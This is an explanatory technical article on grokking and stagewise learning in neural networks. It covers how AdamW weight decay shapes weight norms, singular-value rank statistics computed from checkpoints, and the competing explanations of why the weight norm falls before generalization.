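# Weight norms and weight spectra during grokking and stagewise learning

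## Grokking, stagewise learning and how training changes weights

Grokking is generalization that appears long after a neural network has fitted its training data. In stagewise learning, the loss, which measures the network's error, stays flat for a while, drops, and then goes flat again. Training keeps changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers in its matrices, throughout both. Researchers can save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and later measure how the weights changed.

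Researchers are interested in weight statistics because anyone with a checkpoint can compute them without test data. But these statistics also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns error signals into weight changes, so they can change without any change in generalization.

### Modular addition and the delayed jump

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing cells in operation tables and found that accuracy on those cells could stay at chance for a very long time and then climb to 100%.

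Modular addition has become the standard test case. The network is given two numbers *a* and *b* and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a prime *p*. With *p* = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 38 is next to 37. It must learn how the numbers are related from the training examples alone.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the case *p* = 113 in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest, where guessing would score under 1%. Every update used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch (one pass through the data). Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose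 to nearly 100%.

Two quite different solutions fit the same training set, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. A network can store the 3,830 answers more or less one by one, which does not help it with new sums. It can also turn each number into an angle, add the angles with trigonometric identities, and pick the output whose angle matches. Nanda and colleagues found this second solution in the trained weights of their network, which used five frequencies at once. All five waves peak together at the correct answer.

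Power and colleagues produced the most famous grokking curve by training a network on half of the division table modulo 97, without weight decay (a shrinking of the weights at every step). Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy, which here means test accuracy, barely rose until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

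The delay before generalization depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table built from permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when about 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing one more percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. For some tables, the network did not generalize within the training budget. One was *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where the network only memorized its examples, even with 95% of the table in training.

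Comparing runs requires defining when memorization and grokking occur. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines the memorization step as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the grokking step as the first at which test accuracy reaches 90%. The second threshold varies between papers; Power and colleagues used 99%. The choice matters little for a statistic that changes slowly, because test accuracy climbs steeply at the transition. For *p* = 59, Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) was 55.0, 54.6 and 54.2 when test accuracy reached 80%, 90% and 95%, respectively.

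If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, these definitions can date each event only to within 1,000 steps, and a claim about which of two changes came first needs a gap of more than that between them. If a run ends before test accuracy reaches the threshold, it gives only a lower bound on the grokking step.

### Plateaus and drops in the loss

Stagewise learning can happen without a memorized training set. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to output the sums, modulo 17, of neighbouring numbers in a sequence, drawing 256 new sequences at every step. Because examples almost never repeated, training loss and test loss were essentially the same. The loss still plateaued and then fell abruptly.

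By the plateau, the network had already learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number. Its attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier symbols to use) was moving toward the correct positions between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely decreased. When Gopalani and Hu scaled up the attention on those positions during training, the network converged sooner, and scaling it down lengthened the plateau.

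In larger models the stages can be harder to see. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied a language model of about 3 million parameters. It first learned which word-piece tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then developed the circuit that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They identified the boundaries between stages using an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, rather than steps in the loss curve.

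In grokking, test performance improves long after training performance has levelled off, whereas in stagewise learning the two improve together. The same task can produce either pattern. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough of the addition table, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, and both losses fell sharply together partway through training.

In stagewise learning, the training loss already shows when each transition happens, so a weight statistic is useful only if it changes earlier or explains what changed. In grokking, the training loss is flat and close to zero when test performance improves, so someone without test data has little to look at except the weights.

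### One step of AdamW

Most grokking experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from the older Adam. Let *w* be a weight and *g* its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. At step *t*, AdamW updates two running averages, corrects both for having started at zero, and then changes the weight:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

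$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here *m* averages recent gradients and *v* averages their squares. The learning rate η sets the step size, λ is the weight decay coefficient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defaults in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.01. Grokking experiments commonly raise λ to 1, a hundred times the default.

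Dividing by the square root of *v* makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's size. If the gradient holds a constant value *g*, the fraction becomes *g*/(|*g*| + ε), so gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001 both move the weight by almost exactly η. This breaks down only when gradients shrink to the scale of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ gives a step of half η, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about a hundredth of η. A network that has fitted its training data perfectly and keeps training can have gradients that small, so ε has visible effects late in a run.

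Weight decay multiplies the old weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter decoupled this decay from the gradient. Earlier practice added a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by √*v*, like the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrank less than others. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

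The effect of a weight decay coefficient depends on the version of AdamW. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm, the learning rate does not multiply the decay, so a coefficient of 1 would wipe out the old weights at every step. PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) follows PyTorch's convention and points out that decay then enters the update only through ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Grokking papers that report "weight decay 1" use PyTorch's version.

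With η = 0.001 and λ = 1 the factor is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. A weight that receives no gradient therefore keeps 0.999 of its size at each step, and after 4,000 steps it keeps 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or about 2%. It loses half its size every 693 steps. The outcome for other settings, at the same learning rate:

| Decay coefficient λ | Factor per step | Left after 1,000 steps | Left after 4,000 steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
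|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 37% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.01 (PyTorch default) | 0.99999 | 99% | 96% | 90% |

The top row implies that in the modular addition runs of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay alone would have erased almost all of the random starting weights by around step 10,000, when the network generalized. Gradients had therefore created or maintained almost everything in the weight matrices at that point. With the default decay, most of the initial randomness would still have been there.

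Gradients counteract the decay. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and stays well above epsilon gets a push of about 0.001 per step, while decay removes 0.001 times the weight's current size, so the two balance when the weight reaches 1. Real gradients change sign and most weights settle lower, but the example shows how the decay coefficient can set the scale of the weights whether or not the network has learned anything that generalizes. Decay alone multiplies a whole matrix by one number, which lowers the norm but doesn't change any statistic that depends only on proportions within the matrix. Decay also doesn't always cover every parameter, and Truong and colleagues apply it to weight matrices but not to biases, the constants a layer adds to its output.

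Researchers disagree about how much grokking depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularization. Power and colleagues did see it without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) also did in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, where a network fitted its training data on modular division by about step 300 but began to improve on validation data only after step 100,000. The experiments differ in network depth, batch size and task. The delays without weight decay are also longer than the 40,000 epochs of Nanda and colleagues' main runs, so shorter training may explain part of the disagreement.

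Thilak and colleagues also found that weight growth can depend on the optimizer. The norm of the last layer repeatedly grew quickly and then levelled off under Adam, AdamW and the related optimizer RMSProp. They could not produce these cycles with stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale gradients as those optimizers do.

### Singular values

A norm compresses a matrix into one number. Singular values keep more of it. Any matrix *W* is a sum of simple pieces,

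$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which each piece takes one input direction $v_i$, turns it into one output direction $u_i$, and scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions, so the singular values are the strengths of the matrix's independent directions. Their squares add up to the squared norm. Two matrices can thus have the same norm and very different lists of singular values (their spectra): one may put all its strength into a single direction and the other may spread it over a hundred.

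Rank, in its several versions, counts how many directions in a matrix have significant strength. The addition network's map from 512 hidden neurons to 113 outputs could use up to 113 independent directions. Nanda and colleagues found that ten were enough, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The rest of the map had a norm below 0.55% of the whole map's norm.

Singular values also explain the simplest staircases in a loss curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, analysed networks that only multiply matrices together. They took the singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and targets, which splits the task into separate modes, each with a strength *s*. If *u* is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, then under gradient descent from small, suitably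 aligned weights

$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u),$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While *u* is tiny, its growth is proportional to its own size, so almost nothing visible happens; then it rises fast and saturates at *s*. Starting from *u* = 10⁻⁶, a mode of strength 1 reaches 10% of its final value at time 5.8τ and 90% at 8.0τ. A mode of strength 0.5 reaches 10% only at 10.9τ. Between 8.0τ and 10.9τ one mode is nearly finished and the other has hardly begun, and the loss is close to flat.

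*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the waiting time on each plateau for a network with small starting weights. Each plateau is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. The time spent near a saddle grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale, but the time taken to move to the next saddle does not depend on that scale. On each plateau, the network's output matches the target with its weaker singular directions removed.

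These derivations use plain gradient descent without weight decay, so they do not carry over directly to AdamW runs. Stepwise loss curves also appear in settings the theory does not cover. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites them in several kinds of image networks, including vision transformers, when researchers vary the initialization or a related scale. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout is still an open problem, particularly for deeper networks.

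## Computing norms, ranks and distances from a checkpoint

A checkpoint stores the weights as a set of named arrays. To compute weight statistics, a researcher picks out the matrices, computes the singular values of each one, and reduces them to a few numbers. This takes a few lines of code, but the choice of rows, threshold and norm needs care, because different choices can give opposite answers for the same network.

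### Choosing matrices and saving checkpoints

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, following the design of Nanda and colleagues. It has these matrices:

| Matrix | Shape | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, $W_E$ | 97 × 128 | turns each number into a vector of 128 values |
| Query, key and value, $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | 128 × 32 in each of four attention heads | choose which symbols to read and what to copy from them |
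| Attention output, $W_O$ | 128 × 128 | combines the heads' results |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 128 × 512 | feeds the 512 hidden neurons |
| $W_{\rm out}$ | 512 × 128 | reads the result from those neurons |
| Unembedding, $W_U$ | 128 × 98 | turns the final vector into one score (a logit) per possible output |

Mehendale and Chopra left the row for the equals sign out of $W_E$, although the vocabulary of 98 symbols includes it. They also stacked the four heads' matrices into one. A single head's matrix has at most 32 nonzero singular values and the stack can have 128, so ranks computed the two ways are not comparable. Convolutional weights are four-dimensional arrays, so they need flattening into a matrix, usually with one row per output channel, before their singular values can be computed.

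*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) leaves out biases and normalization parameters. These are one-dimensional arrays, so each has only one singular value and its rank is always 1.

Mehendale and Chopra saved the transformer every 250 steps for 25,000 steps. The network has about 220,000 weights, so a checkpoint in 32-bit numbers takes 0.9 MB, or 2.7 MB with Adam's two running averages. The whole run takes about 270 MB with the averages included. They are worth saving, because Mehendale and Chopra had to continue training from old checkpoints for 1,000 steps to rebuild them when studying the optimizer in a second network. Truong and colleagues instead recorded their runs on a geometric grid, in which each step number is a fixed multiple of the one before. This covers fast and slow runs with few records, but the gaps between records grow. If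 each record comes 10% later than the last, records near step 10,000 are 1,000 steps apart.

The weights at step 0 also need saving, because the distance from initialization,

$$D_t = \lVert W_t - W_0 \rVert_F,$$

cannot be computed from norms alone. A matrix can change direction completely and keep the same norm.

### The formulas

Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of a matrix, and let $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$.

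| Statistic | Formula | When every weight doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ | doubles |
| Spectral norm | $\sigma_1$ | doubles |
| Nuclear norm | $\sum_i \sigma_i$ | doubles |
| Effective rank | $\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$ | unchanged |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \,/\, \sigma_1^2$ | unchanged |
| Participation ratio | $\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^4$ | unchanged |
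| Numerical rank | number of $\sigma_i$ above a threshold | can rise if the threshold is fixed |

The Frobenius norm is the weight norm of a single matrix, so it can be computed without singular values. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) notes that the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are Schatten norms with exponents 1, 2 and infinity. The larger the exponent, the more the largest singular value dominates the norm.

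Effective rank, stable rank and the participation ratio all equal *k* for a matrix with *k* equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero, and all approach 1 when one singular value dominates. Between these extremes they differ because they weight small singular values differently. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, give the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It has full rank, but its stable rank stays below 4/3 however large it is. Its effective rank approaches 4 as it grows.

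Stable rank is never larger than effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) also states. Stable rank is at most $\sum_i \sigma_i/\sigma_1$, because squaring a ratio that is at most 1 cannot increase it. That sum equals $1/p_1$, and effective rank, the exponential of the entropy, is at least $1/p_1$.

One strong direction can distort stable rank. Suppose 97 rows of an embedding each contribute a direction with singular value 1, and the equals sign contributes one with singular value 10. The stable rank is 197/100, or about 2. Removing the equals-sign row raises it to 97, but raises effective rank only from 86 to 97.

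Numerical rank depends on the threshold and sometimes on the number format. According to Ipsen and Saibaba, Matlab's default threshold is the matrix's larger dimension times the gap between $\sigma_1$ and the next number the computer can represent. For a 512 × 128 matrix with $\sigma_1$ = 10, that is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻¹² in 64-bit. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, a leftover random direction with singular value 5 that receives no gradient shrinks to about 0.0002 after 10,000 steps, so it counts toward the rank only in 64-bit arithmetic.

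Papers also name these measures inconsistently. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, use "numerical rank" for what most later papers call stable rank, and Ipsen and Saibaba note that "effective rank" has also been used for it. Yunis calls the entropy itself, without the exponential, "effective rank", and divides it by the matrix's rank to compare layers. By that formula, 4 equal singular values give 0.35 and 128 give 0.04, so the values are not comparable between matrices of different sizes. Mehendale and Chopra track an "inverse participation ratio", $\sum_i p_i^4$, which rises as the spectrum concentrates. For *k* equal singular values it is $1/k^3$, so its reciprocal is $k^3$, not the number of directions.

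### A worked example

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has squared singular values that sum to 22, so its norm is √22 = 4.69 and its stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These shares have an entropy of 1.213, so the effective rank is e¹·²¹³ = 3.36. The table compares this matrix with three altered versions.

| Change | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Values above 0.75 |
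|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4.69 | 8 | 1.375 | 1.77 | 3.36 | 4 |
| Double the largest | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 8.37 | 12 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Shrink the last two | 4, 2, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.47 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 2.18 | 2 |
| Halve all | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.35 | 4 | 1.375 | 1.77 | 3.36 | 2 |

Effective rank falls both when the largest singular value doubles, which nearly doubles the norm, and when the smallest ones shrink, which lowers the norm by 5%. A drop in effective rank therefore does not show which change occurred. Checking the norm as well, or better, the singular values themselves, distinguishes the two cases.

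Halving every value, as weight decay alone would do, leaves the three scale-free ranks unchanged but halves the count above a fixed threshold. Any statistic with an absolute cutoff depends on scale in this way, including the fraction of weights smaller than 0.001, which Mehendale and Chopra also logged.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, tried a decay that subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Subtracting 0.5 from 4, 2, 1 and 1 leaves 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank falls from 3.36 to 2.93. In a 257-million-parameter language model, their decay cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17, while validation loss rose by 1.1%. They prefer effective rank to stable rank because effective rank predicted how far they could compress a matrix. The model's quality was preserved when they kept as many directions as the effective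 rank, but dropped sharply when they kept fewer.

An average over layers depends on how the layers are weighted. Andriianov and colleagues weight each matrix by its smaller dimension, while *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) weights by parameter count. In an average over only the 97 × 128 embedding and the 128 × 512 matrix $W_{\rm in}$, the embedding would get 43% of the weight under the first scheme and 16% under the second. For a small network it is simpler to plot each matrix separately.

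### Why a tiny random matrix has high rank

A random matrix with independent entries favours no direction, so its norm is spread over all of them. Mehendale and Chopra's second network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of plain neuron layers without attention). Its first-layer matrix had 128 rows and 194 columns of random starting values, with a norm of about 158 and an effective rank of 114.6 out of a possible 128. Multiplying this matrix by 0.001 would reduce its norm to 0.16 but leave its effective rank at 114.6. A matrix can therefore have a high effective rank and still contribute almost nothing.

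Random weights left over from initialization can also hide a low-rank solution. Suppose training has built ten directions with singular value 10 in a matrix where 118 random directions with singular value 1 remain. The random part holds only 11% of the squared norm, yet the effective rank is 76. If weight decay then shrinks the random part to a tenth of its size while gradients hold the ten strong directions in place, the effective rank drops to 18. The norm falls by only 5%, and the stable rank hardly moves, from 11.2 to 10.0. This takes about 2,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. The learned directions haven't changed, so a large fall in effective rank can come from weight decay shrinking what remains of the initialization.

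### Which norm sets the function

Truong and colleagues computed a total norm for their MLP from its three weight matrices, the embedding *E*, the hidden layer $W_1$ and the output layer $W_2$:

$$\lVert W\rVert = \sqrt{\lVert E\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2}$$

They left out the biases. The total norm grows with the number of weights, so dividing it by the square root of that number helps when comparing networks of different sizes. For *p* = 59, their network has about 88,000 weights in these matrices, and its total norm of 54.6 at grokking gives a typical weight of 0.18.

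The total weight norm can stay level while one layer's norm grows and another's shrinks, but per-layer norms can also mislead. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer has no biases and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, so doubling $W_{\rm in}$ and halving $W_{\rm out}$ doesn't change its outputs. The norm of one of these matrices therefore means little without the norm of the other.

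Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, changes the picture further. For each input it takes a vector of activations *h*, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation *s*, and applies a learned gain *g* and bias *b*:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g\,\frac{h-\mu}{s} + b$$

If *h* = *Wx*, multiplying *W* by 10 also multiplies *h*, μ and *s* by 10, so the factor cancels. The activations (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the gain and bias. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, points out that the factor cancels when the whole matrix is scaled, but not when single rows are. The cancellation also fails for weights that come after the normalization.

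In a network whose last normalization sits just before the unembedding, doubling $W_U$ doubles every logit. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, doubling the logits raises its probability from 88% to 98%. The predicted answer stays the same, but the loss and its gradients change. The unembedding's norm is therefore the one to track in such a network.

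Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm on training sets of different sizes. Across these sizes, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% (standard deviation over mean), while the unembedding norm varied by 3–5%.

The norm of a matrix whose scale cancels out still changes during training. If the loss does not depend on the scale of *W*, its slope along *W* is zero, so the gradient *G* is perpendicular to *W*. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) proves this and applies it to query and key matrices in transformers that normalize queries and keys. A plain gradient step of learning rate η then gives

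$$\lVert W - \eta G\rVert_F^2 = \lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \eta^2 \lVert G\rVert_F^2,$$

so the norm grows at every step, and only weight decay can bring it down. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps are not exactly perpendicular.

The norm also affects how fast such a matrix learns. A perpendicular step of length 0.1 turns a matrix of norm 1 by 5.7 degrees and a matrix of norm 10 by 0.6 degrees. A large norm upstream of a LayerNorm therefore slows later learning, although it does not affect the current output.

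In real networks the cancellation is only approximate. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and the last unnormalized layer as causes. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so scaling up one matrix raises that layer's share of the sum, and the next normalization cannot undo this change.

### Counting the directions a network uses

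The formulas above need only the weights. A more direct test removes directions and runs the network. Mehendale and Chopra keep the *k* strongest singular directions of one matrix, leave the rest of the network as it is, and look for the smallest *k* that passes a test. They use two tests:

- The accuracy-based count, $d_{0.99}$, is the smallest *k* that keeps 99% of the test accuracy.
- The output-based count, $d_{\rm out}$, is the smallest *k* that changes the network's outputs by at most 10%, that is, $\lVert f_{[k]} - f\rVert_F \le 0.1\,\lVert f\rVert_F$, where *f* collects the outputs on all test inputs and $f_{[k]}$ collects them after the cut. For networks trained with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), they first subtract each input's mean logit, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

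Accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the logits for three possible answers are 5, 1 and 0, the first being correct, and a cut changes them to 3, 2 and 1. The prediction stays the same, so the cut passes the accuracy test. But after the mean is subtracted from each set of logits, the change is 65% of the size of the original logits, far more than the output test allows. If the logits had started at 2, 1 and 0, the same change would have made them 0, 2 and 1 and flipped the prediction.

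The margin, which is the correct output's lead over the best wrong one, determines how much the outputs can change before the prediction does. If margins grow during training, $d_{0.99}$ can fall even though the outputs depend on as many directions as before. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, trained on squared error, kept its accuracy with 65 of 128 directions but needed at least 122 to keep its outputs.

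The accuracy-based count needs labelled test examples, but the output-based count needs only inputs, so someone without test data can compute it on the training set.

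## Timing the weight-norm peak against the rise in test accuracy

When a network groks under weight decay, its weight norm usually rises to a peak and then falls, and test accuracy rises during the fall. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, recorded this in a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with the same settings as Nanda and colleagues. The norm was highest while the network was overfitting and dropped below its starting value when the network generalized.

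### Rise, peak and fall

Early in training, the weights are small and the gradients are consistent, so the gradients increase the norm faster than weight decay reduces it. Even after every training example is correct, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss by making the answers more confident. As the training loss approaches zero, the gradients become less consistent and the larger weights lose more to decay. The norm peaks when these two effects balance.

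The weight norm can peak long before the model generalizes. Truong and colleagues saw the peak near step 340 in their MLP, while grokking with *p* = 59 took about 4,000 steps. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would miss this peak, and the norm might appear only to fall after the first save. Checkpoints should therefore be closer together in the first thousand steps than later.

Nanda and colleagues divided their main run into three phases. Memorization lasted until about epoch 1,400, circuit formation until about 9,400, and cleanup until about 14,000. A circuit here is a part of the network that carries out one method of getting the answer. To follow the generalizing circuit while test accuracy was still low, they computed the loss in two altered versions of the network:

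- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies that the final network uses, so it falls as the trigonometric solution improves.
- Excluded loss removes those five frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

During circuit formation, restricted loss began to fall, excluded loss rose, and the sum of squared weights was already falling, but test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorizing solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in networks trained on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Grokking again occurred during cleanup.

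Two gradual changes can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose that on an unseen sum, the memorizing circuit assigns a logit of 10 to a wrong answer, and the generalizing circuit assigns a logit of 3 to the right answer. If the wrong answer's logit falls steadily to 3 while the right answer's rises steadily to 10, the prediction becomes correct when the two cross. If the logits cross at about the same time for many test sums, test accuracy climbs steeply.

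In Nanda and colleagues' run, the norm fell for thousands of epochs while test accuracy barely changed, so a falling norm doesn't show that generalization is close.

### Whether the falling norm is a cause or a result

Liu and colleagues argue that the fall in norm causes generalization. They trained networks with the total norm held at a chosen value, then plotted the final training and test losses against that value. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss followed a U shape with its minimum at a moderate norm, which they call $w_c$. Above $w_c$, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and most generalize badly.

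A network that starts above $w_c$ quickly reaches one of these bad solutions. The training gradient there is almost zero, so only weight decay or some other regularization shrinks the weight norm, and the network generalizes when the norm reaches the zone around $w_c$. In Liu and colleagues' simplest test, a small network learned to copy another network's outputs from 100 examples. With starting weights twice the usual size, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized slowly with a decay of 0.03, and faster with a decay of 1. With starting weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every decay setting.

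Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on ordinary data by using few examples and large starting weights. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. In a molecule-property task, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 without any weight decay, and they attribute this drop to some implicit regularization.

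This account needs an extra step for modular addition, which groks from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that $w_c$ depends on how the network represents the numbers. With random embeddings, the later layers must learn on the order of *p*² separate sums, which takes large weights, but with ordered embeddings they must learn only about *p* cases. A norm that suits random embeddings is then too large for ordered ones, so the norm has to shrink before the network generalizes.

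In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that the norm falls because the network has found a more efficient circuit, meaning one that produces the same logits with smaller weights. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 40 to give the correct answer a logit lead of 10, and a generalizing circuit needs a norm of 20 for the same lead. The usual weight-decay penalty is proportional to the squared norm, so replacing the memorizing circuit with the generalizing one cuts the penalty by three quarters and leaves the training loss unchanged. If the generalizing circuit is also slower to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later.

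Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a small simulation with two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table contributed to the output. The generalizing table's contribution began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing table's, and the total norm fell. When the generalizing table needed more weight norm than the memorizing one to produce the same output, test loss stayed high. When both tables could be learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but its tables are fixed in advance, so it does not show that real networks work this way.

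Changing the amount of training data gives better evidence. Each new example adds to what a memorizing circuit must store, while a generalizing circuit already handles it. There should then be a critical training-set size below which memorizing requires less weight norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a much smaller dataset. Test performance fell back, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found that some networks improved late but only partly, reaching 83% test accuracy in one case. Ungrokking is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the zone account, because the network starts with a norm at which it generalizes and still loses the generalizing solution.

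The two accounts predict the same plot of weight norm and test accuracy but differ on which change comes first. In Liu and colleagues' account, the norm must fall before the network can generalize. In Varma and colleagues' account, the generalizing circuit must grow before the norm can fall without raising the training loss. Both changes were under way during the same 8,000 epochs in Nanda and colleagues' run, so timing alone does not show which account is correct.

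Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, find some truth in both accounts and suggest another link between norm and generalization. When the scale of the weights does not affect the output, as with matrices upstream of a LayerNorm, a smaller norm lets each update rotate the weights further. Lyle and colleagues measure this with the effective learning rate, which for Adam is roughly the learning rate divided by the norm. So a falling norm could speed up the learning of new features even if no particular norm is special. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the accounts of Nanda, Varma and Liu side by side. Distinguishing between them requires interventions such as holding the norm fixed.

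### The norm at grokking

If a zone of moderate norm controls generalization, networks should grok at similar norms. Truong and colleagues recorded the total norm of their MLP at the step where test accuracy reached 90%, without interfering with training:

| What they varied | Settings | Norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of sums used for training (*p* = 59) | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65 | 56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1, 55.7 |
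| Learning rate, over a tenfold range (decay 3) | three values | 48.9, 48.7, 49.1 |
| Weight decay | 3, 1, 0.3 | 49, 55, 63 |
| Modulus *p* | 29, 41, 59, 79, 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61, 67 |

The apparent threshold norm for grokking barely changes with training fraction or learning rate, but it shifts with weight decay. It varied by only 1–2% across training fractions, and by less than 1% across learning rates that changed the grokking step sevenfold (first two rows). But it was 63 at decay 0.3, 55 at decay 1, and 49 at decay 3 (third row). A network with a norm of 55 has therefore already grokked at decay 0.3, is grokking at decay 1, and still has to shrink at decay 3. This means a critical norm measured under one training recipe can't be used to judge a checkpoint from another.

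The balance between gradients and decay explains why decay matters here and the learning rate doesn't. For a weight whose rescaled gradient averages *r*, the balance falls at

$$w = \frac{r}{\lambda},$$

because the learning rate multiplies both the gradient step and the decay, and so cancels. If *r* were the same in every run, a tenfold increase in decay would cut the norm tenfold. The measured norm fell only from 63 to 49, which suggests that the gradients push back harder when decay threatens the fit to the training data.

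The norm in this MLP was probably close to such a balance for most of its descent. Decay alone would shrink the weights nearly fortyfold between steps 340 and 4,000, so the norm would have had to peak above 2,000 to end at 55. That peak implies a typical weight of about 7, but Adam moves a weight by only about 0.34 in 340 steps at this learning rate. Gradients must therefore have cancelled most of the decay. If the norm is nearly level when a network groks, runs that grok at different times will have similar norms when they do. This could explain much of the agreement across training fractions without any threshold.

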